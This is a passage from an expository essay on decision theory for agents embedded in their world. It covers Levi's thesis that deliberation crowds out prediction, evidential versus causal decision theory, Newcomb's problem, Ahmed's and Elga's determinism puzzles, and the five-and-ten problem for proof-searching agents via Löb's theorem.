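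Hájek also rejects several steps in Levi's argument. Rational agents need not be certain that they are rational. Even an agent that is certain it will choose rationally may need time to work out which choice is rational, and until then it can't rule out the other options. Someone who is certain that she won't order the white wine is still able to order it. Hájek considers the objection that an ideally rational agent would see the right option at once. He replies that such an agent would not deliberate at all, so the thesis would become "rationality crowds out deliberation". He cites Robert Stalnaker, who held that deliberation is unnecessary for anyone who knows all the logical consequences of what she knows.

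Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, defend the thesis without relying on bets. ("DARC" is Hájek's acronym for the thesis, which he opposes.) If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you think about the weather, not your state of mind. Philosophers call this *transparency*. Liu and Price argue that the question "What am I going to do?" works the same way for a person making up her mind, because she answers it by considering her reasons. In their example, the owner of a guesthouse asks a guest whether he will have toast, and also whether he expects to order toast today. While the guest is deciding, the second question only repeats the first. He could answer it by reviewing what he has ordered at past breakfasts, but then he would be treating himself as an object of study and would no longer be deciding. Liu and Price reply to Hájek's worry about gaps that anything that takes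 time to update has them, just as an airport arrivals board shows no time for a flight while its flaps are turning.

Liu and Price also argue that much of the dispute is about words. Jim Joyce, one of Levi's main critics, treats an intention that is still forming as a belief about what one will do. The agent revises these beliefs as she deliberates, so on Joyce's view she does have probabilities for her options. Yet Joyce also calls it a fallacy to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should", and he says a deliberating agent may legitimately ignore evidence about what she is likely to do. Liu and Price think this is Levi's central claim in different words. The cosmic-ray agent indirectly breaks Joyce's rule, because it avoids the right-hand road on the basis of when it is likely to take it.

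*Metatickles and Death in Damascus* describes a case in which an agent deliberates using probabilities for her own acts. Tereza can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo at a small cost, and Death may be waiting in either city. As she deliberates, her probability of fleeing changes, and so do the values of her options. Her deliberation ends when that probability is 0.474, because staying and fleeing then have the same expected utility, and both are permissible. Her self-prediction plays a part in her reasoning, contrary to Levi, but it does not identify a best action.

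Recent papers have not settled the disagreement. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) describes a case in which neuroscientists have put a chip in your brain and told you that it will send you for a walk at lunchtime. You can predict the walk from this evidence, but a decision to go would rest on your reasons for going. The paper holds that prediction and decision remain "stubbornly distinct" even though both give you a view of your future. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) distinguishes the probabilities of an outside observer, who can use the frequencies of past predictions, from those of a participant whose choice has been predicted. It holds that while the participant deliberates, nothing she knows should change her probability that the prediction is correct, conditional on the action she chooses. *Self-Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) argues that the case against self-prediction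 supports limiting its use in deliberation but not banning it completely.

### What remains for the theorist

If Spohn and Levi are right, an agent can use something very close to EDT's formula without dividing by zero, because it has a value for *P*(*e* | *a*) directly instead of computing it as a ratio. Frank Ramsey thought it evident that one can have a degree of belief in *q* given *p* without a definite degree of belief in *p*, when *p* is one's own action. Rabinowicz makes the same suggestion about EDT, which needs the probabilities of outcomes given actions but not the probabilities of the actions themselves.

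The view also partly helps the cosmic-ray agent. The agent's belief that it goes right only when damaged implies that it is no more likely to go right than to be damaged. That is a probability judgement about its present choice, so on the strong version the agent has to set it aside while deliberating. The agent is then no longer forced to value the right-hand road at −900, but it isn't led to 100 either, because both values meet Rabinowicz's main requirement that the agent's incomplete set of probabilities could be extended to a complete and consistent one.

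Copies and predictors make the gap harder to maintain. Rabinowicz shows that if an agent has conditional probabilities in both directions, from its action to some other event and from that event to its action, they can fix the probability of the action. Consider the Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent that matches the agent 80% of the time. Let *x* be the probability that the agent cooperates and *y* the probability that the opponent does. If the 80% rate holds whichever player's action we start from, then

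$$x=0.8y+0.2(1-y),\qquad y=0.8x+0.2(1-x)$$

The only solution is *x* = *y* = 0.5, which gives the agent a probability for its own choice whether or not it wanted one. Levi accepts that if deliberation crowds out prediction, cases that specify probabilities for the agent's own choice are not proper decision problems. This excludes some of the cases in which theorists most disagree about the best action, but it doesn't determine what the best action is.

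A program that knows its own code would have to set aside even more, because the code implies the output. It would have to stop using the code, or at least stop deducing its output from it. Rabinowicz suggests that a mind might keep its predictions in one part and its choices in another, with only some information passing between them. A designer could build such a program, but she would have to decide which facts to withhold, and so which facts about the world should stay fixed when the program considers a different action.

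None of this applies to the theorist, who is not choosing a road. Levi, like Liu and Price, restricts the thesis to the person deliberating, while she is deliberating, and allows everyone else to predict her. The theorist has calculated that the agent goes left, so her probability for its going right is zero, and she wants to know whether right would have been better. The agent is in the same position a minute later if it wonders whether it made a mistake.

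*Embedded vs. External Decision Problems* recommends separating the method of constructing counterfactuals from the method of evaluating them. A theorist outside the problem can apply both methods to agents that use neither. For instance, she could imagine a large group of different agents at the same fork, some of which turn right while healthy, and condition on turning right within that group. Turning right is the best action if one in a hundred of the agents that turn right is damaged, since it is then worth 100 − 10 = 90, but not if half of them are damaged, since it is then worth −400. But the universe she is studying contains only one agent at the fork, and the description of that universe does not determine which group she should imagine.

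## Can causal reasoning say what would have happened?

Conditioning gave the right-hand road the wrong value because it counted the cosmic ray, which is a possible cause of turning right, not an effect. *Causal decision theory* (CDT) counts only an action's effects, so an agent that follows it chooses the action whose effects have the highest expected utility. Soares and Fallenstein describe CDT as the standard decision theory among academics, and note that statisticians and economists use the same kind of reasoning under other names.

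The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a way to make this exact. It starts from a *causal graph*, which has a node for each variable and arrows running from causes to their direct effects. Each node has an equation that gives its value, or the probabilities of its values, from the nodes that point to it. To find out what would happen if the agent took action *a*, one carries out four steps:

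1. Find the node for the agent's action.
2. Delete the arrows that point into it, along with its equation.
3. Set its value to *a*.
4. Pass the change along the remaining arrows, using the remaining equations.

This operation is an *intervention*. Everything that is not downstream of the action stays as it was.

In the cosmic-ray case, step 2 removes the arrow from the ray to the turn. The ray then strikes with the same probability *p* whichever way the agent goes. Going right is worth 100 − 1000*p* and going left 10 − 1000*p*, so right is better by 90. The calculation never divides by the probability of going right, so even an agent certain to go left can carry it out.

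The same operation deals with evidential blackmail. Once the arrows into the payment are cut, paying or refusing doesn't change the probability of the scandal. If the agent gives the scandal probability *s* after receiving the message, paying costs 100 + 150*s* million dollars on average and refusing costs 150*s* million, so it refuses.

We can get these answers from the equations because, like the programs in AIXI's rule, they cover inputs that never occur. The closed description of the universe doesn't include such a function, so whoever draws the graph supplies it.

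### Where does the action begin?

Step 1 requires a single node for the action, but an accurate description of a robot contains transistors and no node labelled "the agent's action". Soares and Fallenstein's example of an agent that might overheat shows what can go wrong when a modeller adds one.

Suppose a short answer is worth 5 and a long plan is worth 10, but the heat from computing the plan damages the chip, a loss of 20. A graph that contains only the action and its payoff favours the plan by 10 to 5. Adding a node for the amount of computing, with one arrow to the heat and another to the action, does not correct this. The computing comes before the action, so setting the action to "long plan" cuts the arrow between them and leaves the computing, and therefore the heat, at its actual level. The plan still comes out ahead by 5, although an agent that computed the plan would end up with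 −10.

The modeller can get the right answer by widening the action's node to include the computing, so that the option becomes "work out the plan and give it". But in the cosmic-ray case, a node wide enough to include the circuits that produce a right turn also includes the damage to them, and the right-hand road is worth −900 again. The two cases need different boundaries, and we can tell which boundary suits each case only because we already have an opinion about what would happen. Soares and Fallenstein thought graphs could plausibly capture problems like the overheating agent, but did not find it obvious how.

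### Newcomb's problem

People who agree about the boundary can still disagree about which arrows to cut. The best-known example is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. This version comes from Sandgren and Williamson's *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (2020). A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either nothing or $1,000,000. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. Yesterday, a predictor that is right about 99% of the time put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box. Otherwise, it left that box empty.

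| | Opaque box is empty | Opaque box has the million |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Take both | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

An agent that conditions on its action expects 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 from taking one box and 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000 from taking both. It takes one box, and would do so with any predictor that is right more than 50.05% of the time. An agent that intervenes on its action treats yesterday's prediction as fixed. If *q* is the probability that the million is there, one box is worth $1,000,000*q* and both are worth $1,000 more, so this agent takes both.

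Defenders of two-boxing say that the contents of the opaque box are already settled, so leaving the other box behind gives up $1,000. Gallow's *Decision and foreknowledge* illustrates this reasoning with a simpler case. Two boxes, Lefty and Righty, have the same contents. Each has $100 if a perfectly reliable predictor foresaw that you would take Lefty, and $10 if it foresaw that you would take Righty. If you follow EDT, you would pay up to $90 to take Lefty instead of Righty. A friend who can see into the boxes would think this a waste, because she sees the same sum in both. Gallow argues that you control what you have reason to believe about the boxes, and mistake this for control over what is in them.

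Defenders of one-boxing point out that one-boxers nearly always leave with a million dollars and two-boxers nearly always leave with a thousand. Causal decision theorists answer that this is irrelevant, since each two-boxer got $1,000 more than she would have by taking one box. Soares and Fallenstein think CDT overlooks connections that are logical rather than causal. If the predictor runs a copy of the agent's program, the prediction and the choice must match, just as the identical machines in the Prisoner's Dilemma must act alike. *Can you control the past* accepts that an agent can therefore "control" events it does not cause, including past ones.

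The argument about the friend who looks into the boxes assumes that their contents would have been the same if the agent had chosen differently. One-boxers deny this, so the argument doesn't settle the dispute. A theorist with the complete description is in the same position. Suppose she finds that the agent took one box and received the million. A two-boxer will tell her that taking both would have brought $1,001,000, a one-boxer will tell her that it would have brought $1,000, and she cannot use the description to decide between them.

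### Changing the past or changing the laws

Gallow's general formula for CDT shows where this disagreement enters. In slightly expanded notation, the value of an action *a* is

$$V(a)=\sum_{w}C(w)\sum_{w^*}\text{would}_a(w)(w^*)\,D(w^*)$$

Here *C*(*w*) is the agent's probability that *w* is the actual world, and *D*(*w*\*) is how desirable world *w*\* is. The function *would* takes the actual world and the action, and gives the probability that *w*\* would result. A theorist who knows everything puts all her probability on one world, so the first sum disappears and the value of an untaken action depends entirely on *would*. Gallow treats every theory of this form as a version of CDT and notes that CDT's defenders define *would* differently.

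Causal reasoning is hard even to specify in a deterministic universe. Pruss (2010), in *Causal decision theory and determinism*, explains CDT through an imaginary adviser called Fred, who wants what is best for you and knows everything except what you will choose and what your choice will cause. According to CDT, you should choose the option Fred would be most pleased to hear you had chosen. But Fred knows the past and the laws, which in a deterministic universe imply your choice. If you have two options, the one you won't choose contradicts what he knows, so its value is undefined. Schwarz (2014), in *Decision-making under determinism*, traces the difficulty to the instruction to hold fixed whatever you do not control. You do not control the distant past or the laws, yet together they determine your choice, which you are supposed to control.

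So if you had acted differently, either the past or the laws would have been different. The philosopher David Lewis held that the laws would have been different. On his view, the relevant world matches ours until shortly before the act, when a *small miracle* occurs, an inconspicuous event that violates our laws. After that, the laws hold again. Suppose Nixon did not press the button on his washing machine. In the world where he does, perhaps one extra neuron fires in his brain, he presses the button, and an hour later his clothes are clean. An intervention in a causal graph is similar, since it suspends one equation and leaves everything earlier unchanged.

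The alternative is *backtracking*, in which a different present requires a different past. In *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, Dorr (2016) keeps the laws of nature fixed and holds that history would have been different all the way back, though usually only very slightly until shortly before the act. On this view too, Nixon's clothes would have come out clean. The two views differ over whether an ancient particle would have been somewhere else, which ordinarily doesn't affect anyone's payoff.

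### A bet on the past

In *Causal Decision Theory is false* (Ahmed 2014), Billy offers Suzie a choice between two bets on P. P is the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that Suzie now lowers her hand. She raises her hand to take Bet 1 and lowers it to take Bet 2. She is certain that the laws are deterministic, and she cares only about the money.

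| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 (raise hand) | +$10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 (lower hand) | +$1 | −$10 |

Nothing Suzie does now can affect the state of the world 10 million years ago. If she follows CDT, she therefore gives P the same probability *p* whichever bet she considers:

$$\text{Bet 1: } 10p-(1-p)=11p-1,\qquad \text{Bet 2: } p-10(1-p)=11p-10$$

Bet 1 is better by $9 whatever *p* is, so she raises her hand. But if she raises it, the past determined that she would, so P is false and she loses $1. If she lowers it, P is true and she wins $1. She can work this out in advance. A bookmaker who repeated the offer could take $1 from her every time.

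CDT goes wrong here because it gives weight to results that the laws rule out. If P is true, the nearest world in which Suzie raises her hand is one where P is still true and a small miracle moves her arm, so she wins $10 there. Ahmed shows that Bet 1 is in effect a bet against the laws of nature, since it pays $10 if they fail in the next few minutes and loses $1 if they hold. He argues that CDT, as its founders defined it, does not allow Suzie to exclude the impossible results. While she is undecided, she gives P some probability, and because her bet cannot affect P, CDT gives the same probability to her winning $10 if she took Bet 1.

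The bets have the same structure as Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, where causal decision theorists already accept that two-boxers end up poorer. Ahmed replies that intuitions about the two cases differ. Many thoughtful people take both boxes, but everyone he tried the bets on, "in philosophy seminars and in pubs", preferred Bet 2. The causal decision theorists among them agreed and denied that CDT recommends Bet 1. This informal sample is evidence about what people find plausible, but it does show that CDT's defenders feel the problem too.

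The problem also arises without strict determinism. Ahmed imagines laws of chance under which a bettor who raises her hand should be 20% confident of winning $3 and 80% confident of losing $1, an average loss of 20 cents. If she lowers it, she should be 80% confident of winning $1 and 20% confident of losing $3, an average gain of 20 cents. Raising still pays $2 more than lowering in either state of the past, so CDT again favours the bet that loses on average.

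Suppose a theorist with the complete description finds that P is true and that Suzie lowered her hand and won $1. If the theorist relies on small miracles, she must reach the strange conclusion that Bet 1 would have paid $10 and that Suzie made a $9 mistake, although no one ever collects on Bet 1 in a universe with these laws. If she backtracks, she concludes that Bet 1 would have lost $1 and that Suzie chose well.

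### A bet on the laws

Ahmed's companion case about the laws, from *Causal Decision Theory* (2013), complicates this apparent reason to backtrack. In *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, Williamson and Sandgren (2021) retell it with a scientist who is almost certain that a deterministic theory L is true. She must either endorse or deny L in the last line of her paper. She only wants to be right, so she should plainly endorse it.

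Small miracles undermine this. Suppose L is true and she endorses it. Denying it would have required a miracle, so L would have been false and her denial would also have been right. Now suppose L is true and she denies it. If she had endorsed it, L would have been false, so she would have been wrong either way. If L is in fact false, denying it does at least as well as endorsing it. CDT therefore permits her to deny L, however confident she is that it is true.

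Backtracking gives the right answer to this bet, because L stays true whatever she writes, but Williamson and Sandgren adapt the case into one where it can give the wrong answer. Their scientist is certain of determinism and almost certain that the universe was once in a particular state H. If a different last line would have meant a different past, then denying H would have made H false, and she can again deny what she believes without penalty. Backtracking may therefore lead her to bet against H.

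In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Elga (2021) proved that the conflict does not come from any particular account of counterfactuals. He considers every theory that values an action by supposing that the agent takes it and averaging over what might then be true. EDT does the supposing by conditioning on the action, and CDT does it with counterfactuals about what would happen if she took it. *P*<sub>up</sub> and *P*<sub>down</sub> are the agent's probabilities on the suppositions that she raises her hand and that she does not, respectively. Elga requires only that both obey the laws of probability and give the supposed action probability 1.

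He then sets two problems for an agent who thinks that a deterministic theory D is more likely true than false. In the first, she endorses D by raising her hand and denies it by keeping her hand down, and she wants only to be right. In the second, H is the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with D, implies that she raises her hand. She gets a large prize if H is true and a small bonus if she keeps her hand down. A causal decision theorist should want her to raise her hand in the first problem and take the bonus in the second, as she would take the extra $1,000 in Newcomb's problem. But these verdicts together require

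$$P_{\text{up}}(D)\le P_{\text{up}}(H)\le P_{\text{down}}(H)\le P_{\text{down}}(\text{not }D)<P_{\text{up}}(D)$$

The first step holds because, if D is true and she raises her hand, the state of the world in 1900 must have determined that she would. The second follows from taking the bonus however large the prize is, because if raising her hand made H even slightly more probable, a big enough prize would outweigh the bonus. The third holds because, if H is true and her hand stays down, D must be false. The last means that endorsing D is the better way to be right. Together the steps imply that a number is smaller than itself, so no theory of this kind can give both verdicts. EDT and backtracking violate the second step, and small miracles violate the last.

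### Can the causal theory survive?

Solomon (2021), in *Causal decision theory's predetermination problem*, argues that CDT faces a problem even without an eccentric bet. If a state of the world determines that Suzie will not raise her hand, then raising it in that state is a contradiction, and a contradiction has no sensible utility. The reasoning behind two-boxing still gives this combination of state and act a positive probability, so the expected utility sum includes an undefined term and is itself undefined. Solomon sees three ways out, each with a drawback. One can assume, against the evidence, that nothing has determined the present choice, give up the reasoning that always favours two boxes, or let impossible outcomes count, which leads to Bet 1.

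Some causal decision theorists deny that Suzie faces a decision. James Joyce holds that when each state of the world already entails a single act, an agent who weighs up the states is working out what will happen, not deciding what to do. He still allows for ordinary choices, since someone wondering whether to take an umbrella can use coarse states such as "rain". Sandgren and Williamson reply with a case in which one option loses $100 under one deterministic hypothesis and gains $200 under another, while the alternative pays nothing under either. Barbara is nearly certain of the first hypothesis and Ian of the second. It seems right to advise them differently, but we can't do so with a theory on which neither faces a decision. The reply is persuasive for people who, like Suzie, are uncertain of the hypotheses.

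Sandgren and Williamson's proposal, *Selective Causal Decision Theory*, lets the agent exclude results she knows would violate the laws. For each action, she rescales the probabilities of the remaining states so they sum to 1, then calculates as CDT prescribes. Suzie excludes winning $10 and losing $10. Bet 1 is then worth −$1 and Bet 2 is worth $1, so she takes Bet 2. In the standard Newcomb's problem, the predictor is merely reliable, so the agent has no results to exclude and takes both boxes.

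Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, doubts that the proposal can recommend taking both boxes in every version of the problem, as its authors hope. A predictor whose success the laws guarantee does seem to be an exception. Taking both boxes and finding the million would then violate a law, and crossing that result out leaves one-boxing ahead. It is also unclear how sure the agent must be that a result is unlawful before she crosses it out. Sandgren and Williamson discuss a bettor who is only 99% confident that the past determines her choice in the relevant way. If she may cross out only what is certainly unlawful, she goes back to Bet 1, which loses 89 cents on average if the 99% applies to whichever bet she takes. If high confidence is enough, she must explain why she doesn't treat a 99% reliable predictor the same way. Sandgren and Williamson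 leave open which standard she should use.

The more serious limit for determining the best action appears when there is no uncertainty. A theorist who knows that P is true excludes the combination of P and Bet 1. The only state left for Bet 1 is the one in which P is false. That state has probability zero, so rescaling means dividing by zero. In *Decision, causality, and predetermination*, Kment proposes judging each option on the assumption that it is compatible with all the facts that the decision does not affect. That assumption makes sense for Suzie while she is undecided, but the theorist knows that only one option is compatible with those facts. Both proposals improve the advice to someone who does not know what she will do, but neither gives the theorist a value for the action Suzie did not take.

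Another possibility is to hold different things fixed in different problems. Elga considers a theory that holds the laws fixed when the agent bets on the laws and the past fixed when she bets on the past, and McNamara, in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, defends CDT by appeal to context. Elga worries that nobody has said how the problem determines what to hold fixed, especially when a single choice combines both bets. Fusco (2024), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, treats the laws as a kind of predictor and rejects a different part of the proof. Her causal decision theorist does not have to evaluate both problems by counterfactual supposition from the same starting probabilities, because a choice may also be evidence. Elga does not choose among the ways out, and says he wishes he did not have to.

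The remaining option is to keep both the past and the laws. In *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, Gallow proposes a theory on which two statements are both true: if you had chosen differently, no law would have been broken, and if you had chosen differently, the universe would have begun in the same state. Each sounds right on its own. But the same beginning and the same laws imply the same choice, so no possible world combines them with a different choice. Schwarz explains the theory in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* and is not convinced by it.

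Williamson and Sandgren accept this consequence and bring in *impossible worlds*. Suppose the past and the laws determine that the scientist endorses L. The nearest world in which she denies L then has the same past and laws, and contains a contradiction. L is still true there, so her denial is wrong and she should endorse L. This escapes Elga's proof, which relies on giving probability zero to an act combined with a past and laws that rule it out. It does not help Suzie, because P also stays true when she considers Bet 1, so Williamson and Sandgren still need the crossing-out rule for her case.

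It also needs a limit on how much impossibility to allow. There is an impossible world in which every statement is true, and another in which the scientist both denies L and endorses it, and so wins. Williamson and Sandgren rule these out by counting a world as more distant the more impossible facts it contains. This gives sensible answers in their examples, but they do not define distance precisely. Schwarz had earlier suggested something similar and worried about how to assign a value to a contradictory outcome. The same worry applies to the program whose code and physical laws imply that it returns 5. A theorist who keeps both fixed has to work out what the program would be paid in a contradictory universe where it returns 10.

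## What goes wrong when an agent looks for proofs about its own actions?

Conditioning needs probabilities for actions the agent may never take, and causal reasoning needs a graph that somebody has to draw. If the universe is a program, the agent seems able to avoid both requirements by reading the program and proving what follows from each output the agent could give.

Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, gave an early version of this idea. His agent examines the programs that make up its world, uses what he calls "mathematical intuition" to estimate how they would run given each possible output, and picks the output with the highest expected utility. Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of "could" could look like*, replaced the intuition with proofs, building on work by Dai, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Vladimir Nesov. In his version, the world is a program that takes no input,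 calls the agent's program and returns a utility. The agent has the source code of both programs and searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form "if the agent returns *a*, the world returns *u*". It then returns the action with the largest *u* it has found.

Newcomb's problem becomes a program that calls the agent twice, once to decide whether to fill the opaque box and once to decide which boxes to open. It is easy to prove that this program returns 1,000,000 if the agent takes one box and 1,000 if it takes both, so the agent takes one. In the discussion below his post, Slepnev conceded that when the calls to the agent are this easy to spot, one could replace them with a constant and run the program. Proofs are more useful when the world contains a copy of the agent under another name. If the agent can prove that the copy always returns the same output as it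 does, it will take the copy into account without anyone telling it where the copy is.

Nesov (2010) pointed out in *Controlling Constant Programs* that this kind of control is odd, because the code of a program without inputs already determines its output. Still, the proofs appear to give Emmy the function from actions to utilities that she lacked.

### Five dollars or ten

The simplest case in which this fails is the *five-and-ten problem*. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about the money. Demski and Garrabrant write the agent A and the universe U roughly as follows:

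```
A():
    for a fixed time, look for proofs of statements of the form
        (A() = 5 → U() = x)  and  (A() = 10 → U() = y)
        where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10
    if the search finds a proof with x > y:  return 5
    otherwise:  return 10

U():
    if A() = 10:  return 10
    if A() = 5:   return 5
```

The arrow is the material conditional.

A has to search for statements about A, so its code must refer to itself. Pasting the whole code into itself would never end, because the pasted copy would need a copy too. Programmers avoid this with a trick called *quining*. A program can store a template of its code and rebuild the full text by inserting the template into itself. Similarly, anyone who applies the instruction "Print the following sentence twice, the second time in quotation marks" to itself prints the instruction and its quoted copy. A and U can use this trick to refer to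 each other.

Demski and Garrabrant show that A always returns 5 if its search runs for long enough. By reading U, A can prove that returning 5 yields 5 and returning 10 yields 10. That gives *x* = 5 and *y* = 10, which does not meet the condition *x* > *y*, so one would expect A to run out of time and return 10.

### The Löb argument

The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955. If □*P* means "PA proves *P*", Löb's theorem is that if PA proves □*P* → *P*, then PA proves *P*. This is surprising because anyone who trusts PA's axioms believes □*P* → *P* for every statement *P*, including false ones such as "0 = 1", yet PA can prove □*P* → *P* only when it can prove *P*.

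To prove the theorem, assume that PA proves □*P* → *P*. A method similar to quining gives a sentence *S* that PA proves equivalent to "if *S* is provable, then *P*". Suppose *S* is provable. PA can check the proof, so PA also proves that *S* is provable. PA therefore proves *P*, and by the assumption *P* is true. So if *S* is provable, then *P*. This statement is equivalent to *S*, so we have proved *S*. *S* is therefore provable, and *P* follows. PA can carry out all of these steps, so PA proves *P*.

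The theorem also answers a question that Leon Henkin had asked about a sentence equivalent to its own provability, which Open Logic Project's *Löb's Theorem* uses to introduce the subject. PA does prove that sentence. In the five-and-ten problem, the statement with this self-supporting character is:

*P*: if A returns 5, U returns 5, and if A returns 10, U returns 0.

The argument runs as follows.

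1. Suppose PA proves *P*.
2. Given enough time, A's search finds a proof with *x* > *y*, since *P* has *x* = 5 and *y* = 0. A therefore returns 5.
3. U then returns 5, so the first half of *P* is true.
4. A does not return 10, so the second half of *P* has a false "if" part and is also true.
5. So if *P* is provable, *P* is true. Steps 1 to 4 rely only on the code of A and U, so PA can carry them out and proves □*P* → *P*.
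6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves *P*.
7. A finds a proof with *x* > *y* and returns 5.

A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length covers the fact that A searches for only a fixed time.

The material conditional causes the problem in step 4, where "if A returns 10, U returns 0" is true whenever A doesn't return 10. As a claim about what would happen, the same sentence is false, because U's code returns 10 when A returns 10. Steps 2 and 3 are sound on either reading, but if step 4 failed, the argument would not establish □*P* → *P*, which Löb's theorem requires.

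A can also prove that if it returns 10, U returns 10. The two statements don't contradict each other, because together they imply only that A does not return 10, which is true. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof of *P* a *spurious proof*, and they use the term *spurious counterfactuals* when the same thing happens to agents that don't use proofs. *Spurious Counterfactuals*, a glossary entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of this work appeared, defines these as spuriously low evaluations of an action that are provable only because they are self-fulfilling.

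*Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* argues that the trouble comes from using the logician's "if" in place of the counterfactual "if" to reuse the machinery of proof, and that the substitute's limits should surprise nobody. This seems to be the right diagnosis of step 4. But Slepnev used the logician's "if" because it has exact rules that a program can follow, and an agent that gives it up needs exact rules for the counterfactual "if".

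### Defaults, search order and harder universes

Demski and Garrabrant admit they cheated slightly in their choice of example. A takes the five if it finds a suitable proof and the ten if it doesn't, and this asymmetry lets the spurious proof lead to the five. If A instead took the five by default and the ten on finding a proof that the ten pays more, the genuine proof would be enough, and A would take the ten.

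There is a practical reason to give an agent a default, though. Fallenstein (2013), in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, notes that realistic agents usually can't find the optimal action, let alone prove it optimal. A more modest agent, a "meliorizer", keeps a fallback action and departs from it only when it can prove that another action does better. If the fallback is to take the ten, this agent is open to the same argument as A. Fallenstein finds that a *satisficer*, which only has to prove that its action reaches a fixed target, is safe from this argument. It never relies on a conditional about an action it does not take. If the target were $7 and the satisficer could prove that taking the five brings at least $7, it would take the five and receive $5, so PA would have proved something false. However, a satisficer does not rank its actions, so with a target of $5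 it might take either bill.

One could also remove the default and let the agent look for any proof of what each action leads to, then take the better action. Its behaviour then depends on the order of the search. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, analyses an agent with a halting oracle that can tell it whether PA proves a given statement. For each action, the agent goes through the possible utilities in a fixed order and stores the first one for which the implication is provable. Benson-Tilsen proves that only two things about each action matter, its true utility and the first utility that the agent tests for it. How the agent breaks ties matters as well. Applied to the two bills, with 0, 5 and 10 as the possible utilities, the theorem gives these results:

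| First utility tested for the five | First utility tested for the ten | Tie goes to | Stored for the five | Stored for the ten | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | either | 5 | 0 | Take the five |
| 0 | 0 | the five | 5 | 0 | Take the five |
| 0 | 0 | the ten | 0 | 10 | Take the ten |

The second and third agents differ only in how they break ties, but they take different bills. If PA proved that the second agent does not take the ten, then every statement about what the ten yields would be provable, and the agent would store the first value it tested, which is 0. It would store either 0 or 5 for the five, and would take the five in both cases because it breaks ties in favor of the five. So the agent would not take the ten, and by Löb's theorem PA proves that it doesn't. The same argument applies to the third agent with the bills exchanged, so it correctly takes the ten, but partly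 because of a spurious proof that the five is worth nothing.

The argument only works if the agent knows the order in which it searches for proofs. Benson-Tilsen marks the steps that need this knowledge, where the agent must go from "a proof exists" to "I will find this proof before the others".

More computation does not help. Benson-Tilsen's agent has a halting oracle, so it never overlooks a proof for lack of time, and the first two agents in the table still take the five. For A, extra time causes the error, because it would fall back on the ten if it had too little time to find a spurious proof.

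Looking for short proofs first works in the original problem, where the genuine proof is very short. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, 2012) explains why this method can fail in other problems. Suppose the universe performs a long and complicated calculation before it pays out the 10. A genuine proof has to work through the whole calculation, but a spurious proof can skip it because it only has to show that the agent never reaches that part of the code. The harder a universe is to predict, the shorter the spurious proof is compared with the genuine one. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* argues that there are also other ways in which length fails to distinguish genuine proofs from spurious ones.

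Slepnev, who credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem, also shows that a search can be biased on purpose. His agent acts on any valid proof it receives from a separate program, which looks only for a proof that the worse action is best. If such a proof exists, the program finds it, the agent takes the worse action, and the conclusion becomes true. By Löb's theorem, it follows that such a proof does exist. Checking the proof does not protect the agent, because a valid proof can still lead it to the worse action.

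### Being 95% sure

Demski and Garrabrant argue that being uncertain which universe it is in doesn't necessarily keep the agent out of trouble. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still have the usual problem within that 95%.

To see this with numbers, let the agent put 5% on some other universe, where the five is worth *v*<sub>5</sub> and the ten is worth *v*<sub>10</sub>. If it has proved *P*, it values the bills at

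$$\text{five: } 0.95\times 5+0.05\,v_5,\qquad \text{ten: } 0.95\times 0+0.05\,v_{10}$$

The ten scores higher only if *v*<sub>10</sub> exceeds *v*<sub>5</sub> by more than 95. Otherwise a proof of *P* still makes the agent take the five, taking the five still makes *P* true, and the rest of the argument is unchanged. *P* is a statement about two programs, so doubts about whether U is the real universe don't affect whether PA proves it.

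An agent that is uncertain about its own action can still run into this problem through a copy of itself. In the discussion of Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory*, Gurkenglas proposed giving every action an infinitesimal probability, so that the agent disregards any proof about which bill it will take. Garrabrant tested this by adding a twin with the same code and a rule that both get nothing if they choose differently. Let *p* be the agent's probability of taking the ten. The agent can prove that the twins act alike, which makes its expected payout 5 + 5*p*. If it can also prove by the Löb argument that its twin takes the five, the payout is 5 − 5*p*. Garrabrant assumed that an agent with two conflicting formulas defaults to the five, so both twins take the five, as the proof requires. Gurkenglas answered that the twin has the same infinitesimal chance of doing something else, so neither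 proof would be available. That reply is fair for an exact twin, but it requires the designer to find everything in the world that mirrors the agent and make the agent uncertain about that too.

### The person who would have to be blind

People have absurd thoughts about actions they won't take, and these usually do no harm. Someone who thinks she would have to be blind to take the five is in much the same position as the third agent in the table. Both undervalue the five, which is the worse bill anyway. A's absurd thought does harm because it leads A to undervalue the better bill.

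A person seems unlikely to make A's mistake. People seem to look at the bills and ask what each will buy, without asking what their choice would reveal about them. *A Possible Resolution To Spurious Counterfactuals* turns this into the principle that an agent should not infer an option's utility from the fact that it chose that option. Demski and Garrabrant agree that the problem looks easy if the agent reasons only about external consequences, but the agent then needs a way to tell which consequences are external. They conclude that human decision-making does something here that nobody yet understands.

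Shmi, another participant in the same discussion, saw no need for the agent to imagine the other action. It could examine its own algorithm, see that it takes the ten, and stop there, since anything that took the five would be a different agent. Nesov asked what the agent should do if the examination showed it taking the five. An agent that accepts whatever it finds would accept that result too.

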